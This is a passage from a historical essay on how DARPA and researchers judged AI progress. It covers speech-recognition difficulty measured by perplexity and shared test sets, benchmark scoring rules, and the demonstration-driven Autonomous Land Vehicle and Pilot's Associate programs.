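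| Any string of five digits | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100,000 |

So a program manager who judged difficulty by vocabulary would call the second task a hundred times harder than the third, and one who used branching factor would call it twenty times harder. By perplexity, however, the second task is easier. It also requires a recognizer to distinguish only 4,000 sentences, compared with 100,000 in the digit task.

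Perplexity also reflects what people actually say. If nine users in ten ask the original toy system about chess, the last word carries only 0.47 bits of uncertainty and the perplexity falls to 1.41, while the branching factor stays at 1.6. This is realistic, but it lets whoever picks the test sentences partly influence the difficulty. Anyone who sets a perplexity in a specification therefore has to state which sentences or probabilities it is calculated from.

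### Harpy's grammar by IBM's measure

The year after Harpy's demonstration, *Perplexity* (Jelinek, Mercer and colleagues, 1977) used counterexamples to show that vocabulary size and two versions of the branching factor are inadequate measures of difficulty. It then worked out the figures for three real tasks, including AIX05, the document-retrieval grammar on which Harpy had met DARPA's target.

| Task | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Perplexity per word | Perplexity per speech sound |
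|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy's document retrieval (AIX05) | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 | 1.52 |
| IBM's Raleigh grammar | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 | 1.69 |
| IBM's laser patents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 | 2.14 |

A 1,011-word vocabulary allows about 10²¹ strings of seven words. With 35 free choices at each word, there would be about 64 billion, and with 6.41, about 440,000. The last figure is an estimate because it assumes that sentences of every length are equally constrained, but it is the fairest of the three counts of how many sentences Harpy had to tell apart.

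By this measure, Harpy had less choice at each word in its 1,011-word task than in strings of digits, where the perplexity is about 10. Reddy gave similar word error rates for the two tasks, 3 and 2 percent, as one would expect from the perplexities, even though one vocabulary was a hundred times larger.

IBM's Raleigh grammar makes the same point from the other side. It had a quarter of Harpy's vocabulary and about a fifth of its branching factor, yet its perplexity was slightly higher. IBM's program generated the sentences at random, so they were grammatical but mostly meaningless. "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol" is one of them. Meaning could not help a listener guess the next word. (The Raleigh perplexity is higher even than its own branching factor. That cannot happen if both are averaged over the same sentences with the same probabilities, so the group must have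 averaged them differently.)

CMU had never said how likely each of Harpy's sentences was, and calculating an entropy requires those probabilities. The IBM group noted that any grammar of this type has one assignment of probabilities that makes the entropy as large as possible. The 6.41 figure probably comes from that assignment. If so, it is an upper limit, and real users with favorite requests would have made the task even easier.

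CMU's researchers did not hide this. They had discussed the branching factor with DARPA in 1975 and published figures for it, though kube-dojo notes that their 1977 and 1979 accounts disagree on the value. But the figure in use made the grammar look more than five times as open as IBM's later perplexity figure did. DARPA had no published perplexity figure to consult when it judged the program in 1976 and early 1977.

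IBM later ran its own recognizer on AIX05 because CMU had used this task "to meet the ARPA specifications," as Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer wrote in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Continuous Speech Recognition* (1983), quoted by KubeDojo. They also wrote that vocabulary size by itself is "practically useless as a measure of difficulty." The error rate rose with perplexity across their tasks, according to KubeDojo's chapter *The Statistical Underground*. Some of their own tests were narrow too, with one speaker, a headset microphone and a script from which the experimenters had removed false starts.

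The laser patents were the hardest of IBM's three tasks. People read aloud real sentences from patents, limited to the 1,000 most common words. Any word could follow any other, so the branching factor equaled the vocabulary size, but some sequences were far more likely than others. *Further Results on the Recognition of a Continuously Read Natural Corpus* (Bahl and colleagues, 1980) put the perplexity at 24.1 and reported a drop in the word error rate from 33.1 percent to 8.9 percent. Harpy got 3 percent of words wrong on a vocabulary of the same size. The recognizers and speakers were different, so grammar can't account for the whole gap. Still, both systems would have met a milestone of "1,000 words with less than 10 percent error", although IBM's task left nearly four times as much choice at each word.

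### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity measures how many words a recognizer must choose among, but not how alike they sound. A grammar that offers three choices has the same perplexity whether the words are easy to tell apart, like "chess" and "vision," or hard, like "B," "D" and "E." Jelinek acknowledged that entropy is therefore only an approximate measure of difficulty. The last column of the 1977 table partly addresses this by measuring the choice among speech sounds instead of whole words.

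ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity*, a teaching page from a university speech group, shows how much this matters. It lists typical error rates on standard tests from the following decades:

| Test | Vocabulary | Perplexity | Word error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11 | 11 | about 0% |
| Letters and digits | 36 | 36 | 8% |
| Resource Management (questions about ships) | 1,000 | 60 | 4% |
| Air travel requests | 1,800 | 12 | 4% |
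| *Wall Street Journal* sentences | 20,000 | 200–250 | 15% |
| Broadcast news | over 80,000 | 200–250 | 20% |
| Conversation | over 50,000 | 100–150 | 30% |

Spoken letters had little more than half the perplexity of the ship questions but twice the error rate. Conversation was more predictable than news but produced the most errors, presumably because people talking to friends or strangers on the telephone mumble, run words together and change their minds. ISIP also gives a formula, credited to William Fisher of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that predicts word error from perplexity alone. It predicts about 33 percent for conversation, which is close to the rate in the table, but 26 percent for the ship questions, which is more than six times the rate in the table.

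Perplexity is a better measure of difficulty when everything else stays fixed. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* discusses a recognizer that was run on the same test with different language models. Its word error rate was 5.1 percent at a perplexity of 58 and 7.4 percent at 110. People may depend less than machines on being able to predict the words. The same post cites a 1978 experiment by George Doddington and Barbara Hydrick as a reason to think that human listeners can do well when words are hard to predict. The words in that experiment came one at a time from a list of more than 26,000, and the error rate was 2.3 percent.

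McAllaster (1999) proposed a more direct measure. A program generates artificial speech for a text from a recognizer's models of how words sound, and the recognizer then transcribes it. Because the speech fits those models by construction, any errors must come from words that sound alike and that the language model cannot separate. This captures the confusions that perplexity misses. Its drawback for milestones is that the result depends on one recognizer's sound models, while anyone with the grammar and the sentence probabilities can recompute a perplexity.

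### Shared recordings and stated difficulty

In the mid-1980s a DARPA program manager, Charles Wayne, rebuilt the agency's speech research around what became known as the common task method. Every laboratory worked on the same task with the same recordings, and a government body that built no recognizers scored the results. This was close to what Newell's study group had asked for in 1971, although kube-dojo finds no document showing that Wayne took the idea from them.

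The main early task was Resource Management, a set of questions about naval ships such as "Is Puffer's remaining fuel sufficient to arrive in port at the present speed?" Texas Instruments recorded the sentences. The National Bureau of Standards, which was renamed NIST in 1988, gave CMU and BBN a large part of them for building and training their systems. It kept another part back, and sent that out only in the last week of February 1987, for tests ahead of a meeting in March. A laboratory could no longer spend months tuning its system on the test sentences, as it could have done if it had chosen them itself. (Jelinek's lecture describes Resource Management as the task of the 1971–1976 program and gives its perplexity as 2. He seems to have merged two programs a decade apart.)

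The laboratories also reported the difficulty of the grammar next to the score. The vocabulary was 997 words. In one version of the test, the recognizer could use a word-pair grammar, which lists the words that may follow each word, and the perplexity was 60. In another, it had no grammar, so any word could follow any other and the perplexity was 997. CMU tested its recognizer, Sphinx, on both versions. Unlike Harpy, Sphinx did not need to be tuned to each speaker.

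Lee, Hon and colleagues (1989), in *The SPHINX speech recognition system*, reported 96 percent of words correct with the grammar and 82 percent without it. Lee (1990), in *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system*, added a tighter grammar with a perplexity of 20. The figures in the overview are lower, probably because it describes an earlier version of Sphinx. Huang, Alleva and colleagues (1990), in *Improved Hidden Markov Modeling for Speaker-Independent Continuous Speech Recognition*, ran an improved Sphinx on new test sentences that June. Converted to error rates, the three sets of results look like this:

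| Report | Perplexity 20 | Perplexity 60 | No grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | – | 4% | 18% |
| Lee | 4% | 6% | 29% |
| Huang and colleagues | – | 4.3% | 19.9% |

In all three reports, removing the grammar more than quadrupled the errors, even though the vocabulary stayed the same. A claim of "96 percent accuracy on a thousand words" would be true of Sphinx, but a sponsor would learn very little from it. The first two reports gave the perplexity beside the score in the abstract, so a sponsor who read only that paragraph would still learn how much the grammar had helped.

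Resource Management's 997-word vocabulary was about a tenth of the 10,000 words that DARPA had set as the speech goal for Strategic Computing, the large program it launched in 1983. Success on Resource Management did not prove that this goal was near, but DARPA went on to harder tests. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, chart the yearly tests from 1988 on. The vocabulary for speech read from a script grew from 1,000 words to 5,000 and then 20,000, after which the tests moved to broadcasts and telephone conversations. The 20,000-word *Wall Street Journal* test had twice the vocabulary of the Strategic Computing goal, but its speakers read newspaper sentences aloud, which is much easier to transcribe than spontaneous speech.

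The error rate jumped with each new test, and the chart shows it falling again over the following years. A manager who needed to show unbroken improvement would have had good reason to keep the old test. By adding harder ones, DARPA accepted worse-looking scores but got evidence about speech closer to real use.

Laboratories outside the United States could enter too. In one round of the early 1990s, nine sites took the main test, and the French laboratory CNRS-LIMSI had the lowest error rate in the baseline condition. The scorers found that its lead over Cambridge University was not statistically significant. No one ran such a comparison between Harpy and its rivals from outside CMU.

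Keeping an old test alongside the new ones also helps separate progress from changes in difficulty. DARPA's EARS program (Effective Affordable Reusable Speech-to-Text) worked on broadcasts and telephone conversations in the early 2000s. Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues (2006), who built IBM's system, ran it in 2004 on the telephone test from 2003. Its error rate was 16.1 percent, compared with 20.4 percent for the most accurate system in the 2003 evaluation. The recordings were identical, so an easier test cannot explain the drop. But IBM had both improved its methods and used about ten times as much training data, and the effect of each cannot be determined from the error rate alone.

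A shared test can still give systems an accidental advantage. Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, is the source of one of the most widely used tests of conversational speech. Of the 40 speakers in its standard test set, 36 also appear in the training recordings, some of them in as many as eight conversations. A recognizer can therefore do well partly because it was trained on those voices. Nobody intended to supply this knowledge, and researchers could detect it only by comparing the lists of speakers. A companion test, CallHome, uses calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually, and systems trained on Switchboard do worse on it.

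### Did shared tests narrow the methods?

When every laboratory competes on one score, each has a reason to use whatever method lowers that score fastest. In speech recognition, that method was statistical modeling, which estimates its parameters from recordings and text. Statistical methods then spread through computational linguistics. By kube-dojo's count, one of the 39 papers at the field's main conference used them in 1990, and 48 of the 62 did in 2003.

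Moore, a British speech researcher, described the incentive in a paper about training data, with the question "when will enough be enough?" in its title. He wrote that systems trained on large collections of data readily beat those built on knowledge of phonetics or linguistics, and that more data almost always lowers the word error rate. A laboratory can therefore improve its score by buying more recordings, without learning anything new about speech. A researcher with a promising theory of how people understand each other may have no results by the next yearly test, and may lose funding before the theory has had time to work. This resembles the complaint, made after 1976, that DARPA had set targets too early for an immature field.

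The main reply is that statistical methods won because they worked better. Jelinek later showed a slide comparing ways of giving a recognizer the pronunciations of words. With phonetic pronunciations, accuracy was 35 percent when experts estimated the statistics and 75 percent when the statistics were estimated from data. With crude pronunciations taken from spelling, and statistics from data, it was 43 percent. kube-dojo cautions that the slide doesn't explain the experiment in detail. But if the figures are roughly right, they undercut Jelinek's famous joke that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist. Estimating the statistics from data instead of relying on experts added 40 points, and using the linguists' phonetic pronunciations instead of spelling added 32.

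Common tests also allowed new methods to replace old ones. Huang, Baker and Reddy recall that linguists and AI researchers doubted that such simple statistical models could represent language. The tests gave the statisticians a way to prove the doubters wrong. For years afterward, nearly all the best recognizers used one kind of statistical model for sounds, the Gaussian mixture. Around 2010 deep neural networks began to replace it, with much lower error rates on the same conversational test. Baker had built Dragon and Reddy had led the work on Harpy, and both they and Huang regard common recordings as critical to the whole development.

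That is good evidence that a shared test can let in a new method once the method performs well. It doesn't show how many ideas researchers dropped because success would have taken ten years of poor scores. A sponsor worried about this could fund some work that is exempt from the yearly test, and still ask the researchers to report their results on the common recordings.

### The scoring rule is part of the difficulty

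Tests that use the same recordings and grammar can still differ greatly in difficulty, depending on what the sponsor counts as a correct answer. If a recognizer gets 96 percent of words right and its errors fall at random, it will get every word of a seven-word request right about 75 percent of the time (0.96⁷ ≈ 0.75). If one wrong word can send a ship to the wrong port, the 75 percent figure is the relevant one. Counting only semantic errors raises the score instead, as it did for Hearsay-II. DARPA's air travel task, which followed Resource Management, raised this question again. Novices asked about flights in their own words, and researchers working on the task considered the share of requests understood more important than the share of words recognized.

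The same arithmetic applies to current AI models. A model with a 97 percent chance of answering any test question correctly on a single try would score about 86 percent if a question counted only when the model answered it correctly five times in a row. This assumes that the tries are independent (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86).

Real errors are not independent in this way, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same few questions. Requiring more tries then lowers its score less than the calculation suggests. But if the rule also requires right answers to reworded versions of each question, it can expose a weakness that the original wording did not reveal. The right score depends on how the model will be used. Someone who can check each answer and ask again may reasonably use the first, while someone who wants to leave a model running unattended needs the second.

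A test's name can also mislead, for example if a "reasoning" test measures school arithmetic. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare language models, to see whether each measured the ability it was named for. They found recurring weaknesses in how the designers defined the ability, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, even though the difference between 96 and 98 percent on a 500-question test is just ten questions.

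## Scheduling public demonstrations: the Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA's speech contractors in the 1970s worked for five years before the agency held them to a score. Its next big AI program, Strategic Computing, announced in October 1983, included a robot truck called the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV). The contractor had nine months to get the truck driving in front of an audience, and then had to demonstrate something harder every few months.

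### Why the director wanted dates

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed to spend about $600 million over five years on a program arranged in layers. The top layer was three military applications: the truck, an assistant for combat pilots and a system to help the Navy manage a battle. The next layer was the abilities they needed, such as vision and speech, followed by the computers to run those, and then the chips. The applications were supposed to "pull" everything underneath. A truck that has to see the road at 60 km/h needs faster vision programs, and those need faster computers, so researchers in both fields would know what to build.

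Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office and had conceived the program, preferred to build up the lower layers first and let the uses follow. But Robert Cooper, the agency's director, had to sell the program in Washington, and the Good Science Project's history of the three applications recounts that he wanted politicians to see what they were paying for. He thought each application needed a target date and interim milestones to prove that the work was on course. Kahn considered technical progress too uncertain for such promises. He felt that Cooper was imposing the habits of NASA, which aimed more at single difficult feats than at broadly useful technology. Kahn eventually gave in, and DARPA got its larger computing budget.

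The truck was originally meant for military reconnaissance. DARPA described a vehicle that could cross up to 50 km of open country by itself. It would plan a route from a digital map, revise the plan when sensor readings didn't match the map, and identify targets on arrival. It would need to see where it was going at speeds of up to 60 km/h. DARPA estimated that vision alone would take 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while the most powerful conventional computers of 1983 could execute 30 to 40 million. The plan therefore depended on computers at least 250 times faster, which nobody had built yet.

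### The milestones and the extra twenty percent

Clinton Kelly, who had earlier funded walking robots at DARPA, took charge of the truck. Kelly and Ronald Ohlander, who managed the agency's AI research, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. Kelly thought the answers far too cautious. "I took those numbers," he recalled, "and sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers protested, and the two sides settled on a schedule that the researchers still considered too hard, although Kelly thought it was too easy.

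In 1971 the speech researchers had persuaded their sponsor to reduce the vocabulary target from 10,000 words to 1,000. For the Autonomous Land Vehicle, the sponsor instead pushed for a harder task. That kept the written target ambitious but did not guarantee a hard test, because a team that cannot do the whole task by the demonstration date still has to show something.

Several versions of the schedule survive. The National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, an account of research on unmanned ground vehicles, gives the speeds planned in 1983. The truck was to drive on roads at up to 10 km/h in 1985, rising to 80 km/h by 1990. It was to start driving off-road in 1987 at up to 5 km/h, rising to 10 km/h by 1989. In 1986 it was to start avoiding obstacles on the road, beginning with simple flat-sided objects about 100 meters apart.

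*Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) lists a demonstration for each year. In the last, in 1990, the truck would cross 20 km of woodland and 50 km of road at up to 50 km/h, already a lower top speed than in the 1983 plan. The builders published a third list in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985). They planned a 20 km drive for 1986 and a 10 km drive across country for 1987, while the Army list has 5 km for each year.

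A judge would need to know which list was binding. The words "up to" are also a drafting problem because they set a maximum speed but no minimum, so under a literal reading a truck moving at 1 km/h would comply.

### One kilometer in May 1985

In August 1984 DARPA awarded the main contract to Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, for $10.6 million over 42 months. The first demonstration was due in November 1985. Late in 1984 DARPA added an earlier one for May 1985, perhaps to coincide with congressional budget hearings.

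Martin Marietta's engineers built an eight-wheeled vehicle with a white fiberglass shell ten feet high and a video camera on the front. According to Lockheed Martin, the company's successor, 80 military and academic officials were waiting at the end of its run. The vehicle drove 1,016 meters along a paved, mostly straight road near Denver in 1,060 seconds. It steered by its camera for 870 meters, or 86 percent of the distance, and drove blind for the rest, which the rules allowed for up to a quarter of the distance.

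Whenever the vision program could not find the road, the truck drove blind, using its compass and odometers to follow a stored map. The team had surveyed the center line of the whole track to within 15 cm. A scout vehicle in enemy territory would have no such survey. The truck drove blind 18 times, for a total of 146 meters. Most of these stretches were shorter than a meter, so a few long ones must account for nearly all of the distance.

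But the truck could not have stayed on the road using the map alone. Lowrie and colleagues put the navigation system's error at 0.2 percent of the distance traveled, or 2 meters after a kilometer. The truck was 3 meters wide and the road 6, leaving 1.5 meters on each side. The camera had to keep correcting the truck's position, so the test did require vision, but only of a smooth road with visible edges.

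DARPA said the truck was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. That is fair compared with Hans Moravec's robot cart at Stanford, which took about ten minutes to travel each meter while it located obstacles. But the National Academies also describe a 1971 version of the cart that followed a white line at "a slow walking pace," roughly the truck's average speed. That cart lost the line after about 15 meters. The truck's real advance was driving a kilometer without needing a painted line.

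It also seems to have missed its own speed requirement. Lowrie and colleagues list the target as 5 km/h, and 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds is about 3.5 km/h. Leighty and Lane nevertheless report the run as 1 km at 5 km/h. The engineers' own arithmetic suggests why the truck was slow. Processing a picture took several seconds, and meanwhile the truck kept moving along the path computed from the previous picture. Each path therefore had to last for two rounds of processing:

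speed × 2T < L

T is the time needed to process one picture, and L is the length of the planned path. Steering errors grew by about 2 cm for every meter of path, on top of a fixed 30 cm. The engineers allowed a total error of 50 cm, which limited L to 10 meters (0.3 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.5). At 5 km/h, or 1.4 meters per second, T had to stay below 10 / (2 × 1.4) ≈ 3.6 seconds. But the vision program produced only 238 descriptions of the road during the run, one every 4.5 seconds on average. At that rate, the formula gives a maximum speed of about 4 km/h.

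The main concessions were public. DARPA itself had set the 75 percent rule, and Lowrie and colleagues published the rule, the survey and the schedule in a conference paper before the end of the year. They added that the first two demonstrations "did not involve major breakthroughs in the state of the art," whereas those of 1986 and 1987 would require significant advances. An official who watched the demonstration without reading the paper could have missed all this.

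### From November 1985 to the end of the program

For the second demonstration, in November 1985, DARPA no longer let the truck fall back on the map when vision failed. The truck had to reach 10 km/h on a straight, take a sharp curve at 3 km/h, stop at a T-intersection, turn around and drive back. The truck still carried a map of the road network, and it now had a laser scanner to measure distances. A human test conductor entered the plan for the course, and a deadman switch could halt the vehicle. The truck passed, though it often behaved erratically. Leighty and Lane credit it with driving 5 km at 10 km/h by the end of 1985, but their paper is dated October, so that figure may be the plan rather than the result.

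*Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987) reports that in June 1986 the vehicle covered 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h, coped with changes in the road surface and took a near-hairpin curve. The run went so well that Kelly repeated it for the press a few weeks later. The published plan had promised obstacle avoidance for 1986, and in October, at a less public review, the truck steered around objects on the road. It also reached 20 km/h, but on a stretch with no obstacles.

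The 1986 milestone had combined the distance, speed and obstacles in a single drive. Showing them separately is easier, because a faster truck has less time to detect an object and plan a way around it. The truck's 4.5 km was less than a quarter of the 20 km on Martin Marietta's list, but 90 percent of the 5 km on the Army's.

The most impressive drives came in August 1987, when a team from Hughes, another contractor, brought its own planning and obstacle-avoidance software to Denver. The truck chose a route from a digital map and drove it across open country, around gullies, bushes and rock outcrops. The National Academies call this the first autonomous cross-country drive based on sensor data. In about a year of trials, the truck traveled at 3.5 to 5 km/h and completed about 75 percent of its traverses, some several kilometers long. The truck could reliably detect only obstacles at least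 two or three feet high, so the team chose routes with nothing smaller that could endanger it. This choice of routes matters more than the speed, because a scout vehicle cannot limit itself to terrain without small rocks.

The formal demonstration that November took place on the road. The truck averaged 14 km/h, four more than required, and reached the required top speed of 20 km/h. It steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 km/h.

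| Date | Martin Marietta's 1985 plan | What the truck did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km at 5 km/h, using vision over 75% of the way | 1,016 m at an average of 3.5 km/h, using vision 86% of the way |
| November 1985 | 5 km at 10 km/h with sharp corners, using vision all the way | Passed a course with a sharp curve and a turnaround, with no map override |
| 1986 | 20 km at 20 km/h, with intersections and obstacles | June: 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h. October: avoided obstacles, and separately reached 20 km/h on clear road |
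| 1987 | 10 km cross-country at 5 km/h | August: cross-country at 3.5–5 km/h on selected routes. November: up to 20 km/h on the road, 8 km/h around trash cans |

The day after the November demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to review the program. Takeo Kanade of CMU praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven." He said much of the company's work was "shopping" for existing techniques to put together for a show. DARPA quietly abandoned the remaining milestones and kept the truck as a test vehicle for researchers, though few came to use it. It canceled the program in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency, so nobody attempted the demonstrations planned for 1988 to 1990. DARPA had already lowered its claims for vision in 1987, when it dropped "reconnaissance in a dynamically changing environment" by 1993 from its projections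 for the rest of Strategic Computing.

### How the schedule changed the work

The truck was meant to draw on new research in vision and computing. Martin Marietta got its contract in August 1984, but most of the vision researchers got theirs between January and August 1985, and three groups waited until 1986. When DARPA moved the first demonstration up to May 1985, it ensured that the truck would run without the vision researchers' results.

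The engineers therefore bought parts they could get immediately. Their VICOM image processor was not especially good, but it was available, and one of the University of Maryland researchers who supplied the vision software knew how to use it. The early software also relied on the test road being regular. Turk and colleagues explain that the first version assumed the road filled the same share of every picture. A person could set the color values that separated road from dirt by hand at the start of a run, but the right values changed with the weather, the season and the camera.

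Maryland's first program for working out the shape of the road performed well in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. Its replacement, the "flat-earth" program, treated the ground as flat, which made it fast but inaccurate, and it failed on hills. A third program could handle hills but not curves. A fourth could handle both, but it was too slow for the truck's computers, so the team postponed it to the second phase of the contract. The flat-earth program made more sense under a deadline, but the team would have had reason to work on the fourth if the milestones had rewarded accuracy on unfamiliar roads.

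Speed targets had a similar effect on research. By the formula above, a truck that plans 10 meters ahead at 20 km/h has 0.9 seconds to process each picture. A team without a faster computer can either do less with each picture or drive farther before taking the next one and accept larger errors. Turk and colleagues needed just over two seconds per picture in 1987, and at top speed the truck could travel 18 meters between pictures. Martin Marietta also had to neglect questions best studied at low speed, such as how to separate the road from the rest of a picture.

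Advanced Decision Systems, another contractor, wrote an obstacle-avoidance program that worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a parking lot. A demonstration on a road would never have exposed this limit. To find such a limit, a sponsor has to ask to see the program run somewhere else.

The team also rehearsed the June 1986 demonstration. Preparation began the previous December, and in the last two months the team ran more than 400 tests, including 60 runs over the entire track. Practice is prudent with an eight-ton vehicle, but as with Harpy's training sentences, each time the team fixed a problem on that road and ran the truck again, the final drive became weaker evidence of how it would perform on other roads. No one tested the truck on a similar road that its builders had never driven.

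DARPA had also promised vision researchers that they could try their programs on the truck, but it was being used for demonstration rehearsals. The truck's computers did not run Unix, the operating system the universities used, and Martin Marietta was not connected to the ARPANET, the research network, until at least late 1987. Researchers therefore had to travel to Denver and rewrite their software there, where the staff had little time to help them. Chuck Thorpe of CMU feared that the researchers would become subcontractors for demonstrations and that the program's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos."

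DARPA knew about the narrowing early. At a meeting in July 1985, two months after the first run, Martin Marietta proposed to operate two trucks, one for researchers and one for demonstrations. The demonstration truck "would sacrifice generality in algorithms as necessary to meet demonstration objectives." A second truck might have helped, but the company was too busy with demonstrations to provide one. The press and Congress seem not to have heard about the proposal, and Kelly issued the news releases and invited reporters to watch the runs.

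### Navlab

Ohlander had expected this problem and arranged for CMU to work with its own vehicle. In late 1984 its researchers were already using Terregator, a six-wheeled robot built for an earlier project. By December the robot was making continuous runs in a Pittsburgh park, five months before the truck's debut in Denver. Wallace, Stentz and colleagues (1985), in *First Results in Robot Road-Following*, claimed the first demonstrations of road-following robots. Those runs were also narrow tests. The vision system sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads, and the researchers marked the edges of the path with masking tape.

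In May 1985 CMU proposed to convert Chevrolet vans into mobile laboratories, at less than $1.2 million for the first two. Budget cuts reduced the plan to one van, called Navlab. Navlab was running tests by early 1986, initially at 10 cm per second, about a tenth of the Autonomous Land Vehicle's average speed in its first demonstration. Thorpe liked to say that it had "onboard power, onboard computers, onboard sensors, and onboard graduate students." The students could change a program and watch the result from inside the van. No reporter was there to see it if the van drove into the grass, so the group could try methods that would probably fail.

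CMU deliberately made the task harder over time by adding bad light and rough ground. One of its later methods was ALVINN, a neural network trained to steer on examples of a person driving. Dean Pomerleau developed it partly to avoid tuning programs by hand for each road. The National Academies credit it with raising road speeds from 20 km/h to over 80 km/h by 1991. The 1983 plan had set 80 km/h for 1990, so CMU reached the truck's speed target about a year late, with a technique that Strategic Computing had discounted.

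This comparison favors Navlab more than it should. CMU had three more years than Martin Marietta and much better computers by the end. Although CMU was free from demonstrations, it did not produce a general vision system either, and in 1991 the group still held that no single system could handle every kind of road. ALVINN had trouble when someone cut the tall grass beside a road it had learned and the grass turned brown.

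High speed was also possible on an easy enough road. In the late 1980s a team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich drove at 100 km/h on the autobahn, where regular curves and clear markings made driving easier. Its system did not detect obstacles, and shadows or puddles could confuse it. A sponsor can learn little about a robot driver from its speed unless the specification also fixes how difficult the road is, just as a sponsor can learn little about a speech recognizer from its vocabulary size.

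### What the demonstrations were good for

Cooper was right about the politics. The Good Science Project concludes that the applications helped DARPA win its larger computing budget, and that money also paid for the vision research at CMU and elsewhere. Navlab might not have existed without the truck. FlightGlobal, covering a 25th-anniversary celebration that Kelly attended, credited the truck with helping to make today's autonomous ground robots possible.

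It is harder to argue that the demonstrations protected the truck's own funding. J. C. R. Licklider had blamed the end of the 1970s speech program partly on the lack of a good device to show people. This time DARPA had such a device and showed it repeatedly, but canceled the program anyway after spending over $13 million on the first phase. The demonstrations could impress a public that had no use for the truck, but the program still lacked a customer. The Army had no requirement for robot combat vehicles, and one officer complained that the truck was huge, slow and white and would make an easy target. By contrast, the Navy and the Air Force had helped plan the other two applications and supported them with money.

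The demonstrations also revealed problems that laboratory work had not. In the fall, low sunlight glittered on polished pebbles in the road surface and confused the vision program. Shadows, dirt from other vehicles and fresh asphalt patches also caused errors. Off the road, the laser scanner registered a dense bush as an obstacle even when the truck could have pushed through it. According to the National Academies, such cases led researchers to ask not only whether an object was present but also whether the vehicle could safely cross the ground at its current speed. The Hughes software, which linked route planning closely to what the sensors detected, influenced later designs.

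However, these lessons came from driving outdoors, which did not require a public event. CMU found similar problems in a park. The cross-country results came from a visiting team's experiments, after Martin Marietta had made its software easier to modify and its engineers had begun working closely with the universities. Still, the schedule deserves some credit, because it had called for cross-country driving in 1987 and the truck did it that year. In the same period, CMU's software and one of DARPA's new parallel computers finally reached the truck, so the "pull" that Cooper had wanted was starting to work when the program ended.

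DARPA continued its demonstrations with Demo II, another robot vehicle program, which it began in 1992, this time with the Army's full backing. The vehicles drove cross-country routes of the kind a military scout might take, but the organizers again selected obstacles that the sensors could detect. The National Academies caution that the reported cross-country speeds, from the ALV onward, apply only to such controlled conditions, and that most experiments in unknown terrain "remain to be done."

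## Counting every aim: Pilot's Associate, fleet planning and Japan's Fifth Generation

When DARPA canceled the truck, it still had Strategic Computing's other two applications, an adviser for fighter pilots called Pilot's Associate and a battle management system for the Navy. It could point to an impressive cockpit simulation and to a planning tool that naval officers in Hawaii were using. Each application included several separate promises, and a report on what a machine did can easily leave out the promised work that was never done. Counting by application would suggest two successes out of three without showing those omissions.

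Both surviving applications relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One rule might be that if a fuel tank stops draining while its pump is running, a valve may be stuck.

### An adviser for fighter pilots

DARPA described the finished Pilot's Associate in some detail. It was supposed to:

- monitor the aircraft and catch the early signs of a malfunction;
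- adjust the mission plan as threats changed;
- advise on tactics, drawing on experienced pilots and current intelligence about the enemy;
- learn one pilot's preferences, such as how sensitive the controls should be after damage to a wing;
- exchange some of what it learned with the associates in other aircraft;
- take spoken commands in a cockpit with up to 115 decibels of noise, and reply in speech and pictures;
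- do all this in real time, on computers small and rugged enough to fly.

Monitoring the power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone might take several thousand rules, which the computer would have to process perhaps 100 times faster than was possible in 1983. DARPA also chose a demanding final test that, unlike any of the land vehicle's milestones, would measure whether the machine helped anyone. It would compare pilots' combat performance on instrumented flight ranges with and without the associate.

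The contract did not require a particular score on this test. Air Force engineers at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio planned most of the work, and in 1985 and 1986 they prepared a description of the system. In Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 history of Strategic Computing, an Air Force scientist recalls that the statement of work became "an almost philosophical document," with no detailed requirements or performance specifications. The scientist was defending the arrangement, which let the government buy research toward a goal and set the objectives as it learned more. That is a reasonable way to buy research, but it also meant that the contractors had no written performance target to meet.

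DARPA chose two teams in February 1986. Lockheed's received $13.2 million for air-to-air combat, and McDonnell Aircraft's received $8.8 million for attacks on ground targets. Both companies also put in their own money because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next Air Force fighter.

In March 1988 Lockheed ran its system through a simulated flight. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. According to the Good Science Project, the system took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. In combat, which could not be slowed to match the computer, advice that a pilot needed within two seconds would arrive after twelve.

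The Air Force was pleased anyway and decided to aim for a version that could fly missions within three years. The slow speed was less of a problem than it looks, because Lockheed had not run much of the software on the fastest machines available and the program's managers expected small computers to be fast enough by 1993. If computers double in speed every two years, a sixfold gap closes in about five years, which also gives 1993. In a second demonstration, in November 1989, the system worked from less reliable sensor data and used some programs that Lockheed had rewritten in faster languages.

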